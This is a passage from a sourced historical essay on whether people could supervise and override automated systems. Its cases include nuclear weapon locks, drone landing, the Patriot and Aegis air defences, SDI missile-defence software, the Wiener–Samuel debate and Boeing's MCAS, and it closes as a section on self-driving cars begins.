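The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). They considered readiness more important and thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose. Locks threatened their role, because a commander with a locked weapon would have to wait for somebody else's code to use it. A 1961 State Department paper, described on the website The President and the Bomb, raised the concern that the military might overestimate its authority over the custody and use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of the locks also stood to gain. Civilian leaders would get more control, and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories developed the devices, would get more money.

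The published record of this dispute contains no timed trial like the Navy Yard's. The Joint Chiefs' argument rested on a real trade-off, because any lock that stops an unauthorised person can also stop an authorised one, for example if the code gets lost. A test could have measured how many seconds the code added and how often it arrived garbled, but not how much delay was worth accepting to prevent an unauthorised explosion. Kennedy settled that question for Europe in June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) committed the government to locks on all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

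The order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. Bruce Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, alleged that Minuteman had received locks too but that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set them all to 00000000. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist that required crews to make sure only zeros had been dialled in. In his account, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one. When he told Robert McNamara, who as defence secretary had considered the locks essential, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

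The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) disputed this, citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code switches will normally be at zero, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 edition adds a step in which the crew insert an unlock code.

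Part of the disagreement is over the term "permissive action link", which means a lock on the warhead. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused these links with other systems for controlling use. In silo-based missiles, according to War on the Rocks, staff unlock the link before they fit the warhead. The zeros Blair described were on a panel in the crew's underground control centre.

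The Air Force's denial may be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning a switch on the panel released a "secure code" to the launch equipment, so the zeros may have meant only that the crew had no further code to enter. That would not make the arrangement any safer, because the crew had everything they needed to enable the missiles until the enabling code was removed from the control centres. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes the need to remove the code and so end the centres' ability to launch independently. Blair had a stake in the issue as a founder of Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, but the manuals and the official history do not depend on his word.

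The Strategic Air Command could sincerely have thought a code unnecessary. Minuteman missiles were in guarded silos on American soil, and a rule required two qualified people to be present, so a lone officer could not easily launch one. A code that failed to arrive during an attack could also leave a missile useless, but that risk depends on how the code reaches the crew. In the system the command adopted in 1977, the code came in the same message as the launch order. A crew without the code would usually have no order either, so the code added little difficulty beyond the time to dial it in and the risk of a garbled digit. It would seriously hinder mainly crews who were supposed to fire without an order, and the lock was meant to prevent such launches.

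The Strategic Air Command seems to have changed its mind about the lock because it helped to save money on staff. According to Blair, the command wanted fewer Minuteman crews, who would then be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. The official history confirms that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch while one of the two crew members slept. Crews still depend on codes from outside, as F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* explains. Nobody has launched a Minuteman in war, so the effect of the locks on readiness can only be estimated.

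Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, concluded that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concerns about safety. Officers can put usability ahead of safety out of self-interest, but also because they sincerely believe that a slow deterrent would invite an attack. It is unclear from the records of the lock dispute which motive officers had, and many probably had both.

### Who should land a drone?

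Drones threatened the role of pilots, who have led the US Air Force for most of its history. Flying is central to the service's identity. When it took over the Predator drone in the 1990s, it had officers who had qualified as pilots on crewed aircraft fly it, and it did the same with the larger Reaper. A crew near the runway controlled the drones by hand during takeoff and landing, using a joystick and the narrow view from a camera in the nose. The Army let enlisted soldiers operate its drones, and its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator from the same manufacturer, takes off and lands automatically.

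The Air Force claimed that drones need a pilot's skill and judgement, particularly when they carry weapons and share the sky with crewed aircraft. An Air Force Research Laboratory study, *Impact of Prior Flight Experience on Learning Predator UAV Operator Skills* (Schreiber, Lyon and colleagues, 2002), gave this claim some experimental support. People with different backgrounds trained on a Predator simulator, and those with flying experience generally learned to handle and land it in fewer attempts than those without. But they all had to land it by hand, so the study could not show whether drones needed to be landed by hand at all.

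The *New York Times* reported in March 2009 that more than a third of the Air Force's Predators had crashed. Craig Whitlock's 2014 *Washington Post* investigation, *When Drones Fall from the Sky*, reported that the Predator had about 14 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.8 in the years after 2009. It put the Reaper's rate at 3.2 over the latest five years and that of the F-16, a crewed fighter, at about two. The Air Force may have lost aircraft because it insisted on landing them by hand, but the Predator's rate fell by about two-thirds while pilots were still doing so, which suggests that experience and better equipment can also prevent many accidents.

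A comparison between the services seems to favour the Army. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) analysed 221 American military drone accidents over ten years in *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*. Operator error played a part in nearly four-fifths of the Air Force's accidents and about two-fifths of the Army's.

But these are shares of accidents, and a share can be low because other causes are common. Suppose each service flies 100,000 hours. The Air Force has ten accidents, eight of them involving human error, while the Army has 40, of which 16 involve human error. The Army's share is half as large (40% against 80%), but it has had twice as many accidents involving human error. Its other 24 accidents could come from unreliable engines, which have nothing to do with who is at the controls.

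There are other difficulties in comparing the two services:

- The services flew different drones. Soldiers landed the Army's older Hunter by hand, standing beside the runway with a radio control, so the Army's figures from those years do not simply measure automatic landing.
- Investigators classified causes differently. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) attributed only 17% of drone failures to human error, while Tvaryanas and colleagues found human error in about 60% of accidents.
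- The most serious accident category depends mainly on the cost of the damage. The loss of a Predator, at about $4 million, always qualified, while the loss of a small Army drone might not.

A fair test would compare crews landing by hand with crews using automatic landing, on the same model of aircraft, in similar weather and on similar missions. It would also compare pilots with non-pilots using the same landing method, because the Army had changed both the landing method and the type of operator at once, and automatic landing could save aircraft even if every operator were a rated pilot.

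The strongest explanation other than self-interest is historical. The Predator began as a demonstration project without automatic landing, and commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan then wanted every available aircraft, which made it hard to withdraw any for rebuilding. The Gray Eagle came later, so its designers could include automatic landing from the start. In *Air Force UAVs* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force officer, also disputes that pilots had always opposed drones. He describes heavy spending on drones from the 1960s onwards by the Air Force and the secret agency responsible for spy satellites, and attributes many of the programmes' failures to immature technology, high costs and competition from satellites and crewed aircraft. General Ronald Fogleman, who pressed for the Air Force to take over the Predator, was himself a fighter pilot. Ehrhard's publisher belonged to the Air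 Force Association, which promotes the service's interests, but the programmes he describes did exist.

Ehrhard's evidence counts against the idea that pilots simply rejected drones, but it has less bearing on whether they overestimated the need for pilots once the Air Force had accepted drones. The Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, is better evidence on that question. The Air Force initially reserved it for rated pilots too, even though it takes off and lands automatically and its operator directs it with a keyboard and mouse. Difficulty in landing by hand therefore cannot have been the reason. The Air Force could still argue that a pilot understands air traffic and emergencies better, but it gradually relaxed the rule. Around 2010 it began to train officers as drone pilots without first qualifying them on crewed aircraft, and in 2015 it announced that enlisted personnel would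 fly the Global Hawk. It later added automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper.

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that the beliefs of influential people and the identities of the services have shaped America's unmanned weapons, along with what was technically possible. An officer who has spent 20 years in a cockpit may sincerely believe that good decisions come from people with that experience, even with nothing to gain from the belief. The belief would still be a bias if it led the officer to demand stronger evidence for automatic landing than for landing by hand. Accident statistics cannot distinguish this officer from one who is protecting a career, but the remedy for both is to test the two landing methods against a standard chosen in advance.

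### Patriot and Aegis

Service culture can also affect how much people supervise a machine that their service has already accepted. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, two air defence systems that track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Both can run with a human in the loop or, in automatic mode, with a human on the loop, but the two services chose to supervise them differently.

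The Army made automatic mode the default for Patriot. Its 2002 guidance explained that operators facing a ballistic missile have very little time to decide. Crews trained through rote drills, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given them confidence in it. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

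Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the units shot down allied aircraft, killing three people. Automation was only part of the cause, because in some of the incidents a human operator approved the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army had trained its operators to react quickly and trust the system. Counting the system's approval buttons would not have revealed this weakness, but testing operators with false targets could have done so.

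The Navy's approach failed in the opposite way in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending. Trusting the system more would have saved lives. The Navy's manual dates from three years after the disaster, so its warning about faulty equipment is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

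Self-interest does not easily explain this contrast. The Army may have wanted to save on staff and the Navy to protect its sailors' jobs, but Kahn and colleagues do not show that either motive mattered. The targets explain some of the difference more simply, since a crew with seconds to stop a ballistic missile has no time for the discussion that a crew tracking a distant aircraft can hold. This does not fully excuse the Army's choice, because Patriot had mistaken the two allied aircraft for missiles, and that error created the urgency that seemed to justify a quick decision.

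## Could people have controlled the Star Wars missile defence, and who was asked?

A Patriot crew has seconds to decide about a single missile, whereas the defence the United States planned in the 1980s was meant to stop a whole nuclear attack, with much of the equipment in orbit. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, on 23 March 1983, and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) reports that he had not consulted his cabinet or the Defense and State departments. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, therefore began to study whether the goal was achievable only after the president had announced it.

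### Minutes to act

The best time to destroy a long-range missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by the programme's own panel on computing, explains that the missile is then hot, large and fragile, so it is easy to find and hit. Afterwards it releases a carrier with about ten warheads and possibly decoys. The defence must then pick out the warheads during 20 to 30 minutes of flight through space, or shoot them down in the last 40 seconds or so.

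The boost phase lasts four or five minutes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). To control the defence in that phase, people would have to notice the launch, understand it, decide and act within 240 to 300 seconds, including the interceptor's flight. At an illustrative average speed of 8 kilometres per second, an interceptor needs 125 seconds to reach a missile 1,000 kilometres away. That leaves 115 to 175 seconds to detect the launch, rule out a false alarm and get a decision. At 2,000 kilometres, the range that the Eastport group assumed for weapons in orbit, the flight takes 250 seconds and leaves 50 seconds at most.

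The Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that advised Congress on technology, expected this margin to shrink in its study *SDI* (1988). The Soviet Union could introduce faster-burning missiles, and the United States would then probably need lasers or other beam weapons. If the boost phase lasted 120 seconds (an invented figure), the rocket 1,000 kilometres away would arrive five seconds too late even if it set off the moment the missile launched. A laser beam would arrive almost at once, but people would still have less than two minutes for everything else.

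A commander who took ten minutes to decide would have missed the boost phase but could still have fired at the warheads in space, although there would have been about ten times as many targets. Human approval was therefore feasible for the later stages of the defence but very doubtful for the boost phase, on which the later stages depended.

### What "man in the loop" meant

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture* (1988) promised "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" from centres in the United States, but its description of a battle gives people a narrower role. The commander would seek authority to use the weapons, and automated "battle managers" on the satellites would then select the targets. A person would therefore be in the loop for the decision to open fire, but could at most supervise once firing began.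 The description does not state how many seconds the commander would have, so Congress could not tell from it whether he would have time to do more than accept the computers' output.

The commander could have decided some things in advance, for example by setting rules of engagement during a crisis. This would have saved time during an attack, but the commander would have had to decide before seeing any evidence of one.

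The Eastport Study Group promised less, writing that people must control strategic forces but that a purely defensive system might need less human control than nuclear missiles do. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, later gave a reason for thinking so: the interceptors would burn up in the atmosphere if fired at the earth by accident. If a false alarm does little harm, the system can reasonably react with less human checking. But this is an argument for needing less control, and the Heritage paper also assured readers that a human commander would be in charge at all times.

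### Why David Parnas resigned

The computing panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to a *New York Times* report by Mohr (1985), *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. One member, David Parnas, was a software engineer who had worked on programs for Navy aircraft and still consulted for the Navy. He attended the first meeting, thought about the problem and resigned on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

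His argument starts from the fact that a small change in conditions can have a large effect on software, unlike on most other engineered products. If a bridge holds at ten tonnes and at twelve, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold at eleven. But a program that handles 100 targets and 102 targets correctly can fail at 101, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

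Parnas wrote that, in practice, programmers make software reliable by using it and correcting what goes wrong. They had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to repair programs, and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. Nobody could do this for SDI, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The programmers would also not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which of their own satellites would survive. Parnas saw little possibility that people could intervene during the battle to make up for the software's faults.

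He concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could know beforehand that it would, and he had good grounds for this. He also made the stronger claim that nobody could build such a system, and supported it partly by citing his own expertise. He wrote that he understood software engineering as well as anyone he knew, could not do the job even with unlimited resources, and did not expect 20 years of research to change that. An expert's inability to build something is evidence that it is hard, but doesn't prove that nobody ever will.

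### The replies

Commander James Offutt, who helped to run the programme's work on battle management, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. But he said SDI was a research programme meant to find better ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. His reply justifies funding the research but gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

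The Heritage Foundation defended simulation by pointing out that a program cannot distinguish real attack data from simulated data. But a simulation contains only the decoys and tactics that its designers thought of. In a real attack the enemy chooses them, and has an incentive to use ones the designers missed.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave the most substantial answer. It concluded in December 1985 that technology that could be developed in the next several years could produce suitable software, provided the Pentagon redesigned the whole system. Companies had proposed designing the weapons and sensors first and adding software to coordinate them afterwards, and the group found these designs deficient. It agreed with Parnas that complexity severely limited software and that nobody could test the full system except in a war.

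The panel proposed making the parts depend less on each other. Satellites would form small battle groups, each able to track and shoot at targets with little central coordination. Different groups would sometimes waste shots on the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. This design would let engineers test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with nuclear missiles, which the United States had never fired all at once either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners expect about 80% of them to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

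The comparison works for random faults, such as a leaking valve, but less well for software, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. If an unexpected decoy fools one battle group, it may fool all of them at once, and a successful test of one group would not have revealed the weakness. The groups could run programs written by separate teams, but this would cost more, and separate teams may overlook the same thing.

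Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology who stayed on the panel, debated Parnas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide for teaching the case, Bowyer (2002) sums up Parnas's position as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it". Bowyer judges that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it. This is a fair judgement about whether anyone could have been confident that the system would work, although the panel's design would have made many ordinary faults easier to find.

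John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected to the word "impossible". In his *Statement on SDI* (1985), kept in the SAILDART archive of Stanford computer files, he wrote that no principle of computer science rules out ten million or 100 million correct lines of code. He pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had nearly 50 million. This answers critics who had argued from the size of the program, but according to Bowyer, Parnas said his argument did not depend on size. In an earlier draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), also in SAILDART, McCarthy wrote that the telephone software worked when AT&T turned it on, without a complete test beforehand. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that the long-distance telephone system had become dependable only after long use and many modifications.

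McCarthy and Parnas agreed that nobody yet knew what the software would have to do. McCarthy inferred that it was too early to call the software infeasible, and expected the requirements to become clear once engineers had defined the system. Parnas thought they would never become clear enough, because they depended on an enemy's secret choices. Parnas had the better argument on this point, since defining their own system would not show engineers which decoys the enemy would use.

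They also judged success by different standards. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which requires an almost perfect defence. McCarthy noted that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, aimed to stop 60 to 80% of missiles in each phase. At 80% in each of three phases, 0.8% of missiles would get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

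That calculation assumes that the three phases fail independently. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a shared software fault disables all three. On average, about 11 in 100 would then get through, rather than 0.8. But the attacker would not know about the fault and might still be deterred. Parnas's argument therefore badly damages the promise of protecting the population, but does much less damage to the aim of making Soviet planners unsure of success.

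The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious than Parnas. It called dependable software "a formidable challenge" and saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The Heritage Foundation attacked this finding in 1989, complaining that the press had taken "significant" to mean "likely", when the agency had meant only a chance large enough to take seriously. It also accused critics of a double standard, since nobody had tested a full nuclear attack either, and argued that critics had assumed a centralised system, while the Pentagon now preferred a decentralised one.

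Its main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors, each with its own computer, that would need about 700,000 lines of code in total. It also cited a 1986 experiment in which about a million lines of new software guided one rocket into another and worked the first time. This is good evidence that programmers can write such software quickly, but the experiment involved a single target and no enemy trying to deceive the computer.

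Decentralisation also makes the promise of human control less credible. The Heritage paper praised Brilliant Pebbles for giving each interceptor "essentially complete autonomy", and promised a commander who could override the computers and shut the system down. Both can be true if the commander only switches the system on and off. But the more the interceptors can do without instructions, the less a person can correct during the battle. Even shutting the system down would require a working radio or laser link to thousands of satellites while the enemy tries to jam it.

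### Who stood to gain

In his last essay, which was about money, Parnas reported that several people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. He did not name them or say how many there were. If his account is accurate, their interest in the funding had not biased their judgement, since they agreed with him, but it gave them a reason not to say so publicly. An outsider counting the experts who publicly opposed SDI would then have underestimated how many thought it infeasible.

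He also alleged that every member of the computing panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had ever built real battle-management software. The Eastport Study Group lists eight members, not counting what appear to be support staff. Four worked at universities, two at the Office of Naval Research and two at private firms. Officials hoped to spend $33 billion on the programme over six years, so the allegation about profit is plausible for some members, but their affiliations do not show who had or wanted a contract. The daily fee was a smaller incentive, since a member who attended all 17 days of meetings at the advertised rate would have earned $17,000.

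The panel's report criticised the contractors' designs and warned the Pentagon that battle management was the programme's most important problem, which suggests that the members were not simply trying to please their client. The Pentagon office repeated that warning when it summarised the report. Not all the members had made up their minds at the start. In July 1985, Seitz told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible" (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*).

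The programme's interest shows most clearly in its instructions to the panel, which were "to devise" a computing solution and to recommend research towards it. A panel with those instructions can easily conclude that one design is better than another, but it can't conclude that no design will work without rejecting its assignment. Parnas rejected his by resigning. The same experts might have answered differently if the Pentagon had asked them what evidence would justify trusting the system, and whether anyone could obtain that evidence before a war.

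Critics had commitments too. McCarthy accused his colleagues of exaggerating their expertise to support a political cause, and in a later *Statement on SDI* (1985), also from SAILDART, of "wishful thinking". Some had mixed technical and political arguments. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a petition among Berkeley computer scientists from the University of Auckland's website, called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise". Lakoff and York wrote their critical book with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, and York had taken part in the debate over missile defence in the 1960s. McCarthy's accusation also applies to his own side. The programme was considering artificial intelligence for its software, so his field stood to gain from it, and he admitted that his impression that software rarely caused failures in large projects came from reading newspapers.

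Parnas is harder to dismiss as a partisan. He had worked on weapons for years, had no objection to them in general, and gave up a well-paid position to say that the project would fail. However, he told the Los Angeles Times that he was staking his professional reputation on his judgement, which gave him a reason not to change his mind later. According to his curriculum vitae, he received an award in 1987 from Computing Professionals for Social Responsibility, the group that had sponsored the debate with Seitz, and led Science for Peace from 1990. Both came after his resignation, so they are weak evidence of his motives in 1985.

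The United States never built the system, so no attack has tested anyone's prediction. Other engineers could judge Parnas's argument about testing and the panel's design on their merits. The interests of the people making a claim matter more when outsiders could not check it. One such claim was the assurance that a commander would remain in control, which came from the office that wanted the programme to continue.

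Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a second opinion. The agency had no stake in the programme, and its advisory panel included Parnas, Seitz and executives of defence contractors. It delivered a classified report in August 1987, but it and the Defense Department did not agree on a public version until the following spring, after the programme's own office helped to break the deadlock. The department still refused to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy could defeat the system, so the public received only their main conclusions.

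## How have manufacturers judged whether a person can take over from their product?

In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether people could correct a fast machine in time. Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published his warning in May. Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in September. IBM sold computers, so it had more reason than MIT to reassure people about them.

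### Wiener, Samuel and IBM

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but objected that this understanding may come too late. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to change the machine's course and enough information to choose the right action while it is still running. He compared an overseer without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the muscles send back no sense of the body's position. In another example, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

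Wiener also cited as evidence checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that these programs had escaped their makers' completely effective control.

Samuel rejected this, writing that "A machine is not a genie" in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions, in his view, are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

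This is a good answer to anyone who fears that a computer will develop purposes of its own, but it doesn't address Wiener's point about time. The bottle factory ruins its owner even though it does exactly what the owner told it to do. Wiener's checkers example is weak because a program's author can still control it without understanding how it wins. The author can switch it off between moves, and loses only a game if it wins.

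IBM had a commercial reason to prefer Samuel's description. In *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck recalls Samuel telling her that Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. Watson died in 1956, so his worry cannot by itself explain what the company did in 1960. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, IBM's marketing staff later noticed that "thinking machines" frightened customers, and shareholders asked why the company was paying for frivolous research. IBM then began to stress that computers only do what people tell them.

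There is less documentary evidence. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an internal IBM report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, but the council does not mention a commercial motive. McCorduck remembers full-page advertisements from around 1981 assuring the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. When she met IBM's head of research, Ralph Gomory, in 1983, he denied that the company was biased against AI. He said the company had seen little potential in symbolic reasoning, one branch of AI, until a few years earlier, and pointed to its work on robotics and speech recognition. McCorduck later accepted that IBM had taken AI seriously while its advertising suggested the opposite.

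Samuel did not reliably speak for IBM. In a 1983 talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he recalled that the company did not like an engineer wasting its time on checkers. He did much of the work in his own time, and got access to computers at night partly because his program was useful for testing them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article published under his IBM affiliation, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", but also predicted that people would program machines to outperform them in most forms of mental activity. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the advertisements' portrayal of machines as dumb.

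Samuel also kept his opinion after he left IBM. Writing from Stanford University, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and Wiener's concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession". If Samuel had held his view because of his employer, it should have weakened after he left. This is not conclusive, because someone who has taken a side in *Science* has a reputation to protect. But the evidence that commercial worries influenced IBM's advertising is much better than the evidence that they influenced Samuel. A company can repeat the part of its experts' opinion that suits it without having biased the experts.

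### Four seconds or ten

Unlike IBM's message, which was about computers in general, Boeing's judgement about the 737 MAX airliner depended on a measurable quantity, the time pilots would take to respond if software wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds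 later unless they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

Boeing assumed that pilots would begin to correct such a movement within about four seconds. Federal guidelines assume the same response time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But the committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a flight simulator in 2012, and that the pilot had described the result as "catastrophic".

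Fortune (2020) reports that on 1 November 2012 one Boeing employee wrote to another that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether the company should raise its rating of the risk. A higher rating might have led to a more thorough safety review. Boeing concluded instead that crews would typically react within four seconds. The slow reaction time appeared in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News, but Boeing never disclosed it to its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

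One slow pilot does not prove that the average pilot is slow, so Boeing could have believed that four seconds was typical. But the average is the wrong measure for a fault that can destroy an aircraft. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure, the category in which Boeing placed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight, up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion. Suppose, as an illustration, that the sensor misled MCAS once in 100,000 hours and that 99% of crews reacted in time. The remaining 1% would crash once in ten million hours:

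**1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000**

That is 100 times the permitted rate, even though almost every crew coped. A single ten-second result was therefore a strong reason to test more pilots.

A pilot's delay became more dangerous when Boeing strengthened MCAS. The version in the 2012 simulator could tilt the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees per second. The stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to step in, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA a revised safety assessment showing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it, although some FAA flight-test staff did.

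Boeing's simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. A faulty sensor also sets off other warnings. Good Morning America reports the NTSB's finding that the pilots in both crashes faced several alarms, which probably added to their confusion, and that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had timed people responding to a single problem, much as the Navy Yard had tested the effort of moving a gun without a ship rolling beneath it.

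Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The investigators also blamed a badly calibrated replacement sensor and shortcomings in the airline's maintenance and the crew's performance.

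Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped them work out the problem, and they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing was therefore right that pilots could take over from MCAS. However, under the nuclear regulator's guidance on manual actions, the response would count as feasible but not reliable.

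After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. All 157 people on board died. As Wiener described, a person may know the right action and still take it too late.

### What Boeing gained from an easy handover

Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to see the MAX as a 737 that their pilots already knew how to fly. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, avoiding extra simulator training made the aircraft cheaper to operate and encouraged orders. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, which would have cost Boeing $200 million on an order of 200 aircraft.

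In 2013 Boeing decided not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function" because it feared that doing so would raise costs and have "a greater certification and training impact", according to the House committee's report, as quoted by AirInsight. The report adds that an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA permits to do certification work on its behalf, agreed with the decision. Four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

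Delegating certification makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check every part itself. But a representative who raises a problem may delay a colleague's project and annoy the employer that pays them both. The rules also did not require Boeing to share the ten-second result. The committee acknowledged this in a passage that Business Jet Traveler quotes, but called withholding the result "inconceivable and inexcusable". A representative could therefore follow the rules and still leave the regulator misinformed.

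The committee's Democratic staff wrote its full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and they had a political interest in criticising a regulator under a Republican president. The report notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. But the central facts come from Boeing's own documents, and Boeing has acknowledged that its assumption about pilots' response times was wrong.

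In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, a deception that affected the training the FAA required. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year. Boeing has made no comparable admission about the four-second assumption. It may simply have taken a standard figure from the guidelines, as other manufacturers did.

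Motivated reasoning plausibly explains why Boeing then accepted the convenient figure without much testing and treated the inconvenient one as an exception. A deliberate gamble is less plausible, because the crashes and the grounding of the fleet cost the company more than $20 billion, about 100 times the Southwest discount described above. Managers who seriously expected this outcome would have paid for the simulators. Still, the people who had to meet a deadline in 2013 did not personally bear the losses in 2019, so their interests could differ sharply from the company's.

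### Watching a car that drives itself

Unlike airline pilots, who train for emergencies, drivers who buy a partly automated car may get no training. Google and Tesla had to decide whether such drivers would watch the road and take over when necessary. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and its project became the company Waymo in 2016. In 2015, Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

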